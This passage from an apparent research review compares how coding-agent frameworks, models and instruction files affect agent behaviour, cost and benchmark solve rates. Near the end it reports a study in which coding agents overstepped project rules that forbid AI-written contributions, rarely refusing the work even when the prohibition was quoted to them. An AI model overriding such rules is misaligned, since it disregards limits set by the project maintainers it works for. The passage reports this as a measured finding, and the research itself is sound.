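The models can differ in this way even when both succeed. On one task from an energy-modelling project, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each succeeded in all five runs in the generic framework. Opus took 62 actions on average and made about half of its edits by redirecting text into files. GPT-5.6 Sol took 15 actions and made every edit with a Python script.

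Badertdinov and Golubev also tested whether such habits are distinctive enough to identify a configuration. They gave each configuration a profile of eight numbers, such as its share of reading actions and how often it switched between kinds of action, and left out tool names and results. They tried to match profiles from one half of the code repositories to profiles from the other half. Among 107 configurations that all used the generic framework, the closest match was correct 85.5% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing. Differences in which tasks the configurations attempted may have made matching easier.

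The best evidence on how models differ in the clutter they leave comes from *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025), a set of programming tournaments in which eight models competed using mini-SWE-agent. Each model maintains a program that plays a game, such as poker or a tank battle, against another model's program. A tournament has 15 rounds, and before each one the model gets up to 30 steps to improve its code. It keeps only what it has saved in files from earlier rounds.

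Claude Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 files per tournament, GPT-5 created 21 and OpenAI's o3 created fewer than five. On average, 18 of Sonnet 4.5's files and 15 of GPT-5's went unused in later rounds. In one tournament, Sonnet 4.5 had 52 files by the end, including 13 whose names began with `analyze_`, most of which did the same thing to different log files. A few tournaments with very many leftover output files raised GPT-5's average, so it is less typical of the model's behaviour.

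These three models also came out on top of the tournament rankings, so neither tidiness nor mess seems to have decided who won.

The set-up encourages models to create files, since files are their only memory and the prompt suggests writing notes and tests, so we shouldn't expect the same numbers in ordinary bug fixing. But all eight models had the same set-up and framework, yet the one that created the most files created at least six times as many as the one that created the fewest. Yang, Lieret and colleagues also tried three of the models in SWE-agent but reported only how well the programs played, so we don't know whether its editing tools reduced the clutter.

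In the Purdue trajectories, by contrast, the number of near-duplicate scripts per task varied less among the three models in mini-SWE-agent (2.54 to 4.29) than between Sonnet 4.6's two frameworks. Whether the model or the framework matters more appears to depend on the models, the task and what the researchers count.

A tidy workspace isn't always a good sign, because an agent that installs the required packages and tests its program will usually leave more files behind than one that skips those steps. In CLI-Tool-Bench, GPT-5.4 took only 2.3 steps per task in mini-SWE-agent, which gave it few chances to create extra files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often submitted its program immediately after writing it, and in several Go projects it never tried to compile the code.

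### Leftover code in finished patches

Some unnecessary changes end up in the repair itself. *TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory leak in the Linux kernel that SWE-agent fixed by changing 21 lines. Three of these lines were enough, the same three that a human developer had changed. The rest came from two earlier attempts that had failed their tests and from unnecessary edits in the successful one.

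To measure this, they wrote a program that tries to shrink a successful patch. It first removes all the edits the agent made between two test runs and checks whether the patch still passes. If it does, the edits stay out. The program then does the same with whole files and finally with single edits.

On a benchmark of Linux kernel crashes, this removed the following share of the changed lines:

| Framework | Removable share of the patch |
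|---|---|
| CrashFixer (specialised in kernel crashes) | 32.9% |
| OpenHands | 26.6% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 26.0% |
| SWE-agent | 17.9% |

The data don't show that SWE-agent's editing tools lead to cleaner patches than mini-SWE-agent's bare shell. The runs used several models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and the paper doesn't break the results down by model. The program also works only on successful repairs, and the frameworks may have succeeded on different bugs.

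The measure may favour some frameworks because the program can only remove whole edits, so it can't remove a useless line from an edit that also contains a necessary one. According to *AgSpec* (2026), some frameworks have the model write out whole files, while others use search-and-replace blocks or commands that address particular lines. Suppose a change has ten lines, of which only two are needed. The program might remove eight lines if the agent made the change as five small edits, but if the agent made it as one large edit, the program can't remove any and the measure finds no unnecessary lines.

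A removable line may still be useful, such as a check for an unusual input that no test covers. This seems to be a minor problem, at least by the benchmark's own standards. When Mathai and colleagues shrank 330 successful SWE-bench Verified patches, only three then failed the hidden tests.

Those patches all came from SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4. In files that already existed, the program removed 20.0% of the changed lines. When it could also remove new files, the figure rose to 63.5%. Half of all the removed lines belonged to scratch scripts for reproducing the bug, and another 36% to build and configuration files. Whether such files end up in a patch depends partly on whether the framework submits everything in the workspace or only changes to existing files.

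Of the 327 patches that still passed after the program finished, 237 were unchanged from what the agent submitted, so all the removable lines were in the other 90.

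## What public records of agent runs show

Comparisons of two or three frameworks are too small to show how general their findings are. The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard provides a much broader sample, because its maintainers publish every submission's result on every task, and many teams also upload their trajectories.

Two studies of these records seem to disagree, but they mostly measured different things. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 64,380 runs from 126 configurations and 43 frameworks, mostly measuring the shape of the runs. It concluded that the framework usually influences an agent's behaviour more than the model does. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs from 19 configurations, mostly measuring which tasks the agents solved. It concluded that the model is the main driver of both behaviour and success.

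### One model in several frameworks

Three models on the leaderboard appear in six to eight frameworks each. Ma and colleagues treat this as a natural experiment, because the framework varies while the model stays the same, though no researcher arranged it that way. If Claude 4 Sonnet tests its code far more often in one framework than in another, the model can't be the reason, because both runs used the same release.

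A program sorted every action into categories such as exploring, modifying and testing, and its labels closely matched the ones people gave to 500 sample steps.

The measure of the framework's influence is eta-squared, the share of the variation between runs that comes from differences between groups. Suppose three runs in one framework spend 10%, 15% and 20% of their actions on testing, and three runs in another spend 20%, 25% and 30%. The squared distances from the overall mean of 20% add up to 250. If every run had exactly its framework's mean (15% or 25%), they would add up to 150. Eta-squared is therefore 150/250, or 0.60. It would be 0 if the frameworks had the same mean, and 1 if runs in the same framework never differed. (Ma and colleagues used ranks instead of raw values, which keeps a few extreme runs from dominating.)

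| Model | Frameworks | Runs | Median eta-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 8 | 3,985 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 | 5,414 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 3,459 | 0.56 |

Each median covers nine measures of behaviour. The lowest single value was 0.17, and by convention 0.14 or more is a large effect. Differences in task difficulty don't explain these effects, because when Ma and colleagues compared the same model on the same tasks in two frameworks, at least 84.5% of the comparisons for each model still showed a clear difference.

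Eta-squared depends on which frameworks are in the group. Eight similar frameworks would give a low value, and adding one that follows a fixed sequence of steps, like Agentless, would raise it. The three models ran in different sets of frameworks, so the table doesn't show that Claude 4 Sonnet is more sensitive to the framework than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Ma and colleagues measured the model's influence using 33 models that all ran in mini-SWE-agent. They grouped configurations whose runs had a similar shape and compared the influence of the framework and the model's family within each group. The framework explained more of the variation in 44 of 63 comparisons. The exception was configurations with long runs in which the agent kept exploring throughout, where the model's family explained more in 12 of 18 comparisons.

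### What the 64% figure measures

In the study, the framework explains 64% of the variance in how closely run length is related to success, while the model's family explains only 10%. These percentages don't describe differences in how long the runs are.

For each configuration, Ma and colleagues calculated how strongly shorter runs were associated with success, on a scale from −1 to 1. The association was positive in 111 of 119 configurations and negative in four, but its strength varied widely. The variance explained is the share of this variation, after excluding sampling noise, that is accounted for by grouping the configurations either by framework or by model family.

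Many of the 43 frameworks have only one or two of the 119 configurations, and a group of one always fits perfectly. Ma and colleagues therefore shuffled the framework labels 2,000 times to see how much random groups would explain. Random groups explained 33% on average, and at least 45% in the top 5% of shuffles. The result for run length is clearly above this baseline, but those for six of the study's 13 continuous measures are not, including the error rate (35.5%) and the share of actions spent on testing (34.2%).

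The comparison with the 10% for model families is also uneven, because there were only six families and random labels explain much less when there are few groups. The share expected from random labels is roughly the number of groups minus one, divided by the number of configurations minus one. That is 36% for the frameworks and 4% for the families, so part of the 54-point difference comes from the number of groups. Each family also combines models of very different strength, so a low figure for families doesn't mean that the particular model is unimportant.

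Task difficulty is another problem, because agents take more steps on hard tasks and also fail them more often. A long run may therefore just be a sign of a hard task. In all 19 of Mehtiyev and Assunção's configurations, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when they compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps versus 39.6 for failed runs. Successful runs were longer on 63% of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't. The 64% figure comes from comparisons across tasks, so it may partly reflect how different frameworks deal with hard tasks, for example whether they cut the run short.

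### Errors that go with success

The relationship between error rate and success also differs between configurations. Runs with a lower error rate were more likely to succeed in 47 configurations and more likely to fail in 48. The remaining 24 showed no measurable relationship.

Ma and colleagues suggest that what the number of errors means depends on the agent's workflow. If an agent explores at length before it edits, few errors may be a sign that it understood the problem. If it edits and tests in quick succession, many errors may mean that it kept repairing its work.

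A simpler reason may also be that the error count includes failed tests and crash messages, which agents sometimes produce on purpose. In the web shop example, a model might first write a test for an order of exactly 50 euros and confirm the bug when the test fails. That failure counts the same as an error from a mistyped `sed` command. SWE-agent's instructions include reproducing the bug before fixing it, so a careful run there should contain at least one error.

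The even split, which Ma and colleagues treat as direct evidence of a reversal, would also be likely if the error rate had nothing to do with success in any configuration. The better evidence is that the results varied more than sampling noise would predict. They estimate that 69% of the variation between configurations is real. So the direction probably does reverse for some configurations, though an unknown number of the 47 and 48 on either side of the split are there by chance. The framework may not be the cause, since its share of the variance for error rate was within the chance baseline.

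The link between testing and success also varied by configuration. Running a test after an edit was associated with success in 50 configurations and with failure in 33. The model's family explained more of this variation than chance would, but the framework did not. The number of tests an agent runs is therefore a poor measure of how well it works, unless we know how testing relates to success for that configuration.

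### The case for the model

Mehtiyev and Assunção's dataset is smaller but more complete, because nearly every configuration attempted all 500 tasks. The solve rate depended heavily on the model. In SWE-agent, solve rates ranged from 15.1% with Claude 3 Opus to 66.6% with Claude 4 Sonnet, and in OpenHands from 46.8% to 78.3%.

Changing the framework seemed to matter less with each generation of models. The gap between two frameworks was 19.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.8 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.9 for Claude Opus 4.5.

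Mehtiyev and Assunção also counted how often two agents agreed on a task, meaning that both solved it or both failed. Agents that shared one of the two newer models agreed on 85% to 93% of tasks, and those that shared Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed on 71%. Agents that shared a framework but not a model agreed on 47% to 88%. The researchers conclude that the model largely determines which tasks an agent solves.

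### How much agreement to expect by chance

Two agents with high solve rates will agree on most tasks by chance alone. If each solves 76% of the tasks independently of the other, both will solve 58% (0.76 × 0.76) and both will fail 6% (0.24 × 0.24), so they will agree on 64%.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used this calculation to compare the mistakes of people and neural networks in recognising images. They corrected for chance with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. It is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Applying it to Mehtiyev and Assunção's figures gives the following:

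| Shared model | Solve rates | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6%, 53.0% | 71% | 49% | 0.43 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 66.6%, 70.4%, 76.8% | 85–88% | 57–61% | 0.62–0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.3%, 79.2% | 93% | 67% | 0.79 |

Observed agreement rises by 22 points from the oldest model to the newest, while chance agreement rises by 18. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also rises, so higher solve rates don't fully explain the increase in observed agreement.

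But kappa can't be high when two systems' accuracies are very different (*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, 2025). The two agents with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.6% and 53.0% of the tasks, so they had to disagree on at least 19.4% of them. Some of the rise in agreement therefore only reflects the shrinking gap in solve rates.

Differences in solve rate limit agreement even more among agents that share a framework. In SWE-agent, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet can't agree on more than 48.5% of tasks, because their solve rates are 51.5 points apart. The 47% at the bottom of the range probably comes from this pair, which would put their agreement close to the maximum possible. At the top of the range, two models in OpenHands agreed on 88% of tasks, as much as any pair that shared Claude 4 Sonnet.

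A fairer test would compare agents with similar solve rates. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, compared neighbouring entries among the top thirty on the same leaderboard. These differed on a median of 61 of the 500 tasks (about 88% agreement), although they weren't chosen for sharing a model. Kappa doesn't account for some tasks being easy for every agent and others being hard for every agent. The top ten entries all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51.

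The same agent can also get different results on the same task from one run to the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. For one configuration with an average solve rate of 63.5%, they estimate that five runs would all succeed on 49.1% of tasks, all fail on 23.8%, and have mixed results on the other 27.1%. These figures imply that two runs would have the same outcome on roughly 85% to 89% of tasks.

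If Claude 4 Sonnet is about as consistent, agreement of 85% to 88% between frameworks is close to the maximum. This supports the view that those frameworks had little effect on which tasks it solved. It doesn't show that sharing a model produces the agreement, because agents close together on the leaderboard agree about as often. The 93% agreement for Claude Opus 4.5 is better evidence, but it comes from a single pair of agents.

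### Whether the gap between frameworks is shrinking

The gaps of 19.4 and 3.8 points are between SWE-agent and OpenHands, while the 0.9-point gap is between OpenHands and Sonar. The 3.8-point gap leaves out a third framework, EPAM-AI, which solved 76.8% of the tasks with Claude 4 Sonnet. Including it raises the gap to 10.2 points.

The gaps are even larger when more frameworks are compared. Liu and colleagues found a range of 29.8 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet across nine frameworks and 19.8 points for Claude 4 Sonnet across eight. The range is still smaller for Claude 4 Sonnet, but the decrease is much smaller than the one from 19.4 to 3.8.

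Run-to-run noise could account for the smallest gaps. When Bjarnason and colleagues ran each configuration ten times, the best and worst solve rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. A gap of 0.9 points between single runs is therefore almost no evidence of a real difference. Noise could also explain a gap of 3.8 points, but not one of 19.4.

The largest gap, 19.4 points, may be partly due to the model version. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024. Ma and colleagues used only runs with the October version, but Mehtiyev and Assunção's label doesn't distinguish between the two, so SWE-agent could have run the older version and OpenHands the newer one.

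Gaps between frameworks running the same model also tend to shrink as scores approach the benchmark's ceiling. All 19 agents failed the same 55 of the 500 tasks, so a framework can add only about ten points to a model that already solves 79%. A harder benchmark might show larger gaps.

### Short and long instructions

Mehtiyev and Assunção also compared the instructions that Claude 4 Sonnet received in two frameworks. SWE-agent's instructions were about 350 characters long and listed steps such as reproducing the bug and checking the fix. OpenHands' were 5,602 characters long, with separate sections on efficiency, code quality, workflow and debugging.

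The model used different tools in the two frameworks, writing more bug-reproduction scripts in SWE-agent and searching more in OpenHands. It did a similar amount of work in both, with a median of 56 steps in SWE-agent and 60 in OpenHands. It also spent a similar number of actions checking the code, at 18.2 per run in one framework and 20.0 in the other. The same switch of framework came with a gain of 19.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 3.8 for Claude 4 Sonnet, and Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude from this that stronger models depend less on detailed instructions.

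This goes further than the data allow, because the two frameworks differ in much more than their instructions. OpenHands' tools may have helped the older model, or OpenHands' longer instructions may have helped it while something else hurt its performance. The character counts may also leave out the tool definitions, which can be longer than the instructions.

### How far the two studies are compatible

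Claude 4 Sonnet, which appears in both studies, behaved very differently between frameworks (median eta-squared of 0.78) but mostly solved the same tasks. These findings are compatible because a model can often reach a working repair in several ways, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in the Purdue trajectories.

The studies do conflict over behaviour, since Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that the model is the main driver of that too. Ma and colleagues have stronger evidence. They compare six to eight frameworks per model, while Mehtiyev and Assunção's closest look at behaviour covers only SWE-agent and OpenHands, which both let the model choose every step. Ma and colleagues' results also don't suggest that newer models are less affected, since Claude 4 Sonnet, the newest of their three models, has the highest eta-squared. The model still matters for behaviour, as Badertdinov and Golubev found clear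 differences in workflow between models with nearly equal solve rates in the same framework.

A third analysis mostly supports Mehtiyev and Assunção on outcomes. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) used 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified to estimate how much of the variance in ability between configurations came from the model, the framework and the particular pairing of the two. Across all runs, the shares were 53%, 38% and 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one framework, which makes the effects of model and framework hard to separate. Among the 35 runs with enough overlap to separate them, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%. These are rough estimates, with intervals of 54% to 93% for the model and 2% to 39% for the framework.

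Bulut also tried to predict the solve rates of model and framework combinations that the analysis hadn't seen. These predictions were off by 7.4 points on average. The average of the same model's other runs was off by 7.2, so knowing the framework didn't improve the predictions on this benchmark.

The model accounts for a large share of the variance partly because the leaderboard includes both weak models from 2023 and much stronger recent ones. Liu and colleagues found that the top thirty entries were only 8.8 points apart, less than half the range of Claude 4 Sonnet's scores across frameworks. The model can therefore explain most of the variance across the whole leaderboard while the framework determines which of two good models scores higher.

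### How submissions get onto the leaderboard

All these studies depend on what teams chose to submit. A team usually builds its framework around a particular model and adjusts the two together. In Bulut's overlapping runs, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result with EPAM's agent, an average of 53%. With GPT-4o, EPAM's agent solved only 26%, while Agentless and AutoCodeRover solved 38% to 39% with the same model. EPAM's design may suit Claude better, or the team may have spent more time on the Claude version, but the records don't show which.

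Teams also have little reason to submit a poor result. If a framework solved only 65% of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.5, its developers might never have published the run. Leaving out such runs would narrow the gap between the published scores for this model, even if the choice of framework mattered as much as before.

The submission date matters because frameworks change while their names stay the same. Liu and colleagues report that EPAM's agent solved 39.6%, 55.4% and 62.8% of the tasks in three submissions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even mini-SWE-agent, which is meant to hold the framework constant, has changed. According to SWE-bench, results from versions 1 and 2 are not necessarily comparable, because the model requests actions in a different way. Ma and colleagues' runs all used version 1.17.2 or earlier, but newer models tended to run in newer versions, so some apparent differences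 between models may come from framework updates.

The leaderboard also mixes simple agents with systems that make several attempts and choose the best patch, so a higher score may reflect extra attempts rather than better tools or instructions. The labels are often little help in comparing submissions, because only 61 of the 134 that Liu and colleagues examined were labeled with a single model in usable form.

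For these reasons, the records can show that the same model behaves differently in different frameworks as teams use them in practice, but not which part of a framework is responsible or what would happen if a team kept its model and switched frameworks. Answering those two questions requires controlled experiments.

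## Experiments that change only the instructions

Instructions are the easiest part of a framework to test separately, because researchers can change a few sentences without changing the model, tools or tasks. Mehtiyev and Assunção couldn't isolate the effect of instructions when they compared SWE-agent's short ones with OpenHands' long ones, because the two frameworks also had different tools. The experiments in this section test the prompt itself, instruction files that developers keep with a project's code, and reusable guidance documents.

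### Asking for more or fewer tests

Models given the same instructions differ widely in how often they write tests. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed public runs of six models in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. The framework's default prompt has one line about testing, which recommends trying edge cases. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files in 83.6% of tasks and GPT-5.2 in 2.4%, yet their solve rates were similar, at 74.4% and 71.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6% of tasks and solved 63.4%.

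These figures count only new Python files with names such as `test_pricing.py`. A model that only runs the project's existing tests, or runs a quick check in Python without saving it to a file, would score zero. Many of the files also did more to display values than to test them. When Opus 4.5 wrote test files for a task, they contained about 20 statements that print a value and only five that check one automatically.

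Chen and colleagues then changed the prompt for four of the models and ran each on all 500 tasks. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file. For Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, they removed the line about edge cases and prohibited new test files and scripts.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks with new test files | Tasks solved | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
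| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 2.4% → 95.6% | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 62.0% → 97.8% | 371 → 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | No new tests | 97.6% → 30.2% | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | No new tests | 88.4% → 14.6% | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

When instructed to start or stop writing test files, the models did so on 36.8% to 93.2% of tasks. Gemini had the lowest figure only because it already wrote tests for most tasks. With the new prompt, it wrote tests for 184 of the 190 tasks where it previously hadn't.

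None of the changes in solve rate is statistically significant. That doesn't make the ban on tests harmless, because Kimi's 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 6.4 points to a gain of 1.2. DeepSeek's total may also hide a larger loss. On the 373 tasks where it stopped writing test files, it lost 49 solutions and gained 28, and gains on other tasks made up for part of this. (Grouping tasks by what happened in the runs can exaggerate such a loss, so this is only a hint.)

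With the new prompt, GPT-5.2 solved 27 tasks it had previously failed and failed 27 it had previously solved, so its total stayed the same. The prompt may not have caused these changes, because the outcome was the same on 89% of tasks, which is about as consistent as the configuration that Bjarnason and colleagues ran repeatedly unchanged.

The effect on cost was much clearer for three models, and only Gemini's change was within noise. But we can't attribute all of Kimi's and DeepSeek's savings to tests, because the ban also covered other scripts. Each task also had only one run per prompt, and the original runs for every model except GPT-5.2 used a slightly older version of mini-SWE-agent.

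### Repository instruction files

Many projects contain a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which tells coding agents how the code is organised, which commands to use and which conventions to follow. Frameworks such as Codex and Claude Code add it to the prompt automatically. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) introduced CTXBENCH, a benchmark for testing whether these files help. It has 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written such a file.

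Four configurations attempted each task once under each of three conditions: with no instruction file, with one that the agent had generated using its framework's recommended command, and with the developers' own file. The solve rates were:

| Configuration | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
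| Codex, GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

Each figure has a standard error of about four points, so most of the differences could be noise. On average, the developers' files raised the solve rate by 2.4 points and the generated files lowered it by about 2. Neither effect is statistically significant, but the gap of about four points between the two kinds of file is (p = 0.038).

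The files had a clearer effect on behaviour. With either kind of file, agents ran more tests and searched, read and wrote more files. They used `uv`, a Python package manager, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. Part of this gap is probably because files are more likely to mention `uv` in projects that use it. The extra work raised the average cost by 23% on CTXBENCH and by 20% on 300 SWE-bench tasks with generated files, and raised Claude Code's cost from $1.15 to $1.30 per task with the developers' files.

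Gloaguen and colleagues also removed single sections from the generated files and reran GPT-5.2. Without the section on testing, the cost per task fell from $0.47 to $0.37 on CTXBENCH and from $0.33 to $0.28 on SWE-bench, and the solve rate did not change significantly. This is good evidence that the testing instructions caused much of the extra cost.

The files may do little to raise the solve rate because they mostly repeat what an agent can find elsewhere. Three of the four models nearly always included an overview of the code in the files they generated, but agents didn't reach the relevant files any sooner when they had an overview. When the researchers deleted all of a project's other documentation, generated files raised the solve rate by 2.7% on average.

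*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) describes a case where the file did contain something useful. The instruction file for opshin, a compiler project, warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without the file, Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run. With the file in its prompt, it did so 2.44 times and finished about 23% sooner. The comparison covers only a handful of tasks and isn't statistically significant, but the warning is a plausible explanation for the difference, because without it an agent can learn how slow the tests are only by running them.

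Across all three projects in Khatri's experiment, the file again made little difference to success. Claude Code solved 53.3% of its tasks without the file and 55.6% with it, while Codex solved 58.8% without it and 56.9% with it. But with at most 17 tasks per agent, the experiment would have detected a 30-point effect only 57% of the time.

An earlier experiment's findings on cost conflict with CTXBENCH's. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Codex recreate 124 small code changes from ten projects, with and without the project's AGENTS.md. The file reduced median running time by 28.6% and median output tokens by 16.6%. The researchers didn't test whether the code worked.

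The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the median total token count, which includes everything the framework sent to the model, was 1.3% higher with the file. Some disagreement remains, though. In CTXBENCH, GPT-5.2 also ran in Codex, and developers' files made it use 20% more reasoning tokens, which count as output. The difference in tasks may explain this. Lulla and colleagues used only changes of up to 100 lines, and only projects whose files described their structure and conventions. Finding the right place in the code may be most of the work on a small change, so a description of the project could save more time than on a large one.

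### Guidance against wasteful habits

Hu and colleagues at Purdue tested whether instructions can also make an agent do less work. They had already found that Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent reread code, wrote near-duplicate scripts and repeated tests on unchanged code. To reduce these habits, they tried two sets of written guidance and one new tool on the same four configurations. They tested each configuration on the 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks left over from that analysis and on 100 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, which made eight settings. They also ran the unmodified configurations repeatedly to measure how much the results varied by chance.

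The researchers wrote the first set themselves, and added its seven general principles to every configuration's system prompt. For example, the agent should have a concrete hypothesis before it looks up code, revise an existing script instead of writing a similar one, and rerun tests only after a change or new evidence. This guidance cut costs by 7.88% to 41.73% in six of the eight settings, and the changes in the other two were within noise. The only detectable drop in solve rate was 1.5 points, in one Claude Code setting.

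The largest saving was for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mini-SWE-agent. The three habits had made up only about 21% of that configuration's cost in the earlier runs, so the guidance must also have saved money in other ways. For example, each avoided step makes all later requests shorter. The guidance may also have changed habits that nobody was counting.

Adding the same seven principles to both frameworks changed which one was cheaper. The published percentages imply that Sonnet 4.6 originally cost about $0.64 per SWE-bench Verified task in mini-SWE-agent and $0.55 in Claude Code. With the principles, it cost $0.37 in mini-SWE-agent and $0.47 in Claude Code, at almost equal solve rates (73.0% and 73.5%). Much of the original cost difference therefore came from habits that a short text could change. Claude Code's prompt and tools already discouraged some of these habits, so the principles reduced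 its cost less.

For the second set of guidance, each configuration's model analysed its own earlier runs and wrote 23 to 41 rules. These rules detectably reduced cost in only three settings, by at most 22.32%. Many were about specific mishaps, such as shell quoting errors, which Hu and colleagues think made them less useful on new tasks. That explanation is reasonable, but the two sets also differed in length and in who wrote them, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

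The new tool, CodeGraph, lets an agent search code by its structure. It raised cost detectably in four settings, by up to 28.14%, and never reduced it detectably. In Claude Code, it cut rereading by more than 75%, as intended. But each search returned about 5,200 tokens on SWE-bench Verified, compared with about 300 for other ways of looking up code. The main model also took over exploration it had previously left to a cheaper model.

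### When success changes too

In these experiments, a few sentences of instructions often changed whether an agent wrote test files, how often it ran tests, which tools it used and how much it spent. Solve rates mostly moved by a few percentage points, usually within noise. Some of those small changes may still be real, because few of the experiments were large enough to detect a gain of two points, which would be worth having.

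In other cases, instructions did affect success. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. The company's usual evaluations showed no problem. After users complained about quality, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the line reduced quality in combination with other prompt changes, and the company withdrew it after four days.

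Instructions can have a much larger effect when the right response is to do nothing. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks in which the bug was already fixed. Given only the bug report, GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 60.5% of cases. This fell to 36.5% with an added instruction to edit the code, and rose to 88.5% with an instruction to reproduce the bug first and make no change if there was nothing to fix.

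Telling the model to reproduce the bug, without mentioning that it could leave the code alone, produced only 47.5%, so it apparently needed explicit permission to do nothing. On the ordinary, unfixed versions of the tasks, its solve rate stayed between 60.8% and 69.0% with all four prompts, and the confidence intervals overlapped. A standard benchmark would therefore have missed most of the effect. However, when an earlier patch had fixed the bug only partly or incorrectly, the best prompt increased how often GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code alone, from 77.3% to 93.6% of cases.

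Packaged instructions, or skills, help in some cases and hurt in others, and these effects largely cancel out. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 98 public skills in four configurations, with ten tasks written for each skill. On average, agents passed 76.6% of the checks without a skill and 76.9% with one. The best skill, for a configuration library called Viper, raised the pass rate by 17.7 percentage points, and the worst lowered it by 17.0.

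Only six of the 98 skills had a statistically significant effect, and chance alone could produce about five. The Viper result is more convincing because its cause is visible. The tasks expected that library, and half of the runs without the skill never used it. Han and colleagues also ran the same model in Codex and Claude Code, and found that 40 skills helped in one and hurt in the other. But we'd expect nearly half of the skills to switch direction even if none of them had any effect, so this isn't good evidence that the framework matters.

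### How obedience differs by model

*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents follow instructions by adding one rule to the instruction files of 86 CTXBENCH tasks. The rule, tested in four wordings, told agents to put the comment `# @tracked` under the first line of every Python function they added or changed. A run counted as compliant only if every such function had the comment.

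In the same version of Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 obeyed the rule in 64% to 78% of runs, depending on the wording. Claude Sonnet 5 ranged from 72% when the rule was a direct instruction to 17% when it was a prohibition ("Never add or modify a Python function without the comment…"). Two open-weight models in Qwen Code stayed below 21% with every wording, but they were tested only in that framework, so the low rates could be due to either the models or the framework.

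The Purdue guidance also affected models differently within a single framework. With the same seven principles in mini-SWE-agent, near-duplicate scripts on SWE-bench Verified fell by 66% for Sonnet 4.6, 12% for MiniMax-M3 and less than 1% for Qwen-3.5 Plus. These counts vary a lot between runs, but the difference between Sonnet and the other two is large.

The layout of the instruction file seems to matter less. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested a similar comment rule in 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Sonnet 4.6. Compliance did not detectably change with the file's length (25 to 500 lines), the rule's position in the file, or the presence of a contradictory rule in a second file. It did depend on the task, differing by 26 points between two tasks, and it tended to fall as the agent wrote more functions in a session.

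The kind of action a rule requires may matter even more. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested whether four agent configurations followed open-source projects' rules about AI-written contributions. Some runs complied with rules that called for an extra step, such as disclosing the use of AI, but none complied with rules that required the agent to refuse the work. One reason is that agents opened the relevant policy file in only 3.5% of runs. But even when the prompt quoted the prohibition, three of the four configurations never refused, and the fourth, Codex with GPT-5.5, refused in only 10% of runs.

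## Experiments that change tools, feedback or memory

An agent can ignore an instruction, but it can't use a tool that the framework doesn't offer or reread output that the framework has removed from the prompt. Several teams have changed a framework's tools, feedback or memory while keeping the model and tasks the same. Some changed one part at a time, while others changed several at once, which makes it harder to tell which change mattered.

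### The SWE-agent tests of 2024

When Yang and colleagues introduced SWE-agent, they tested its interface by running GPT-4 Turbo on 300 SWE-bench tasks and changing one part of the framework at a time. The complete framework solved 18.0% of the tasks.

| Part | Change | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
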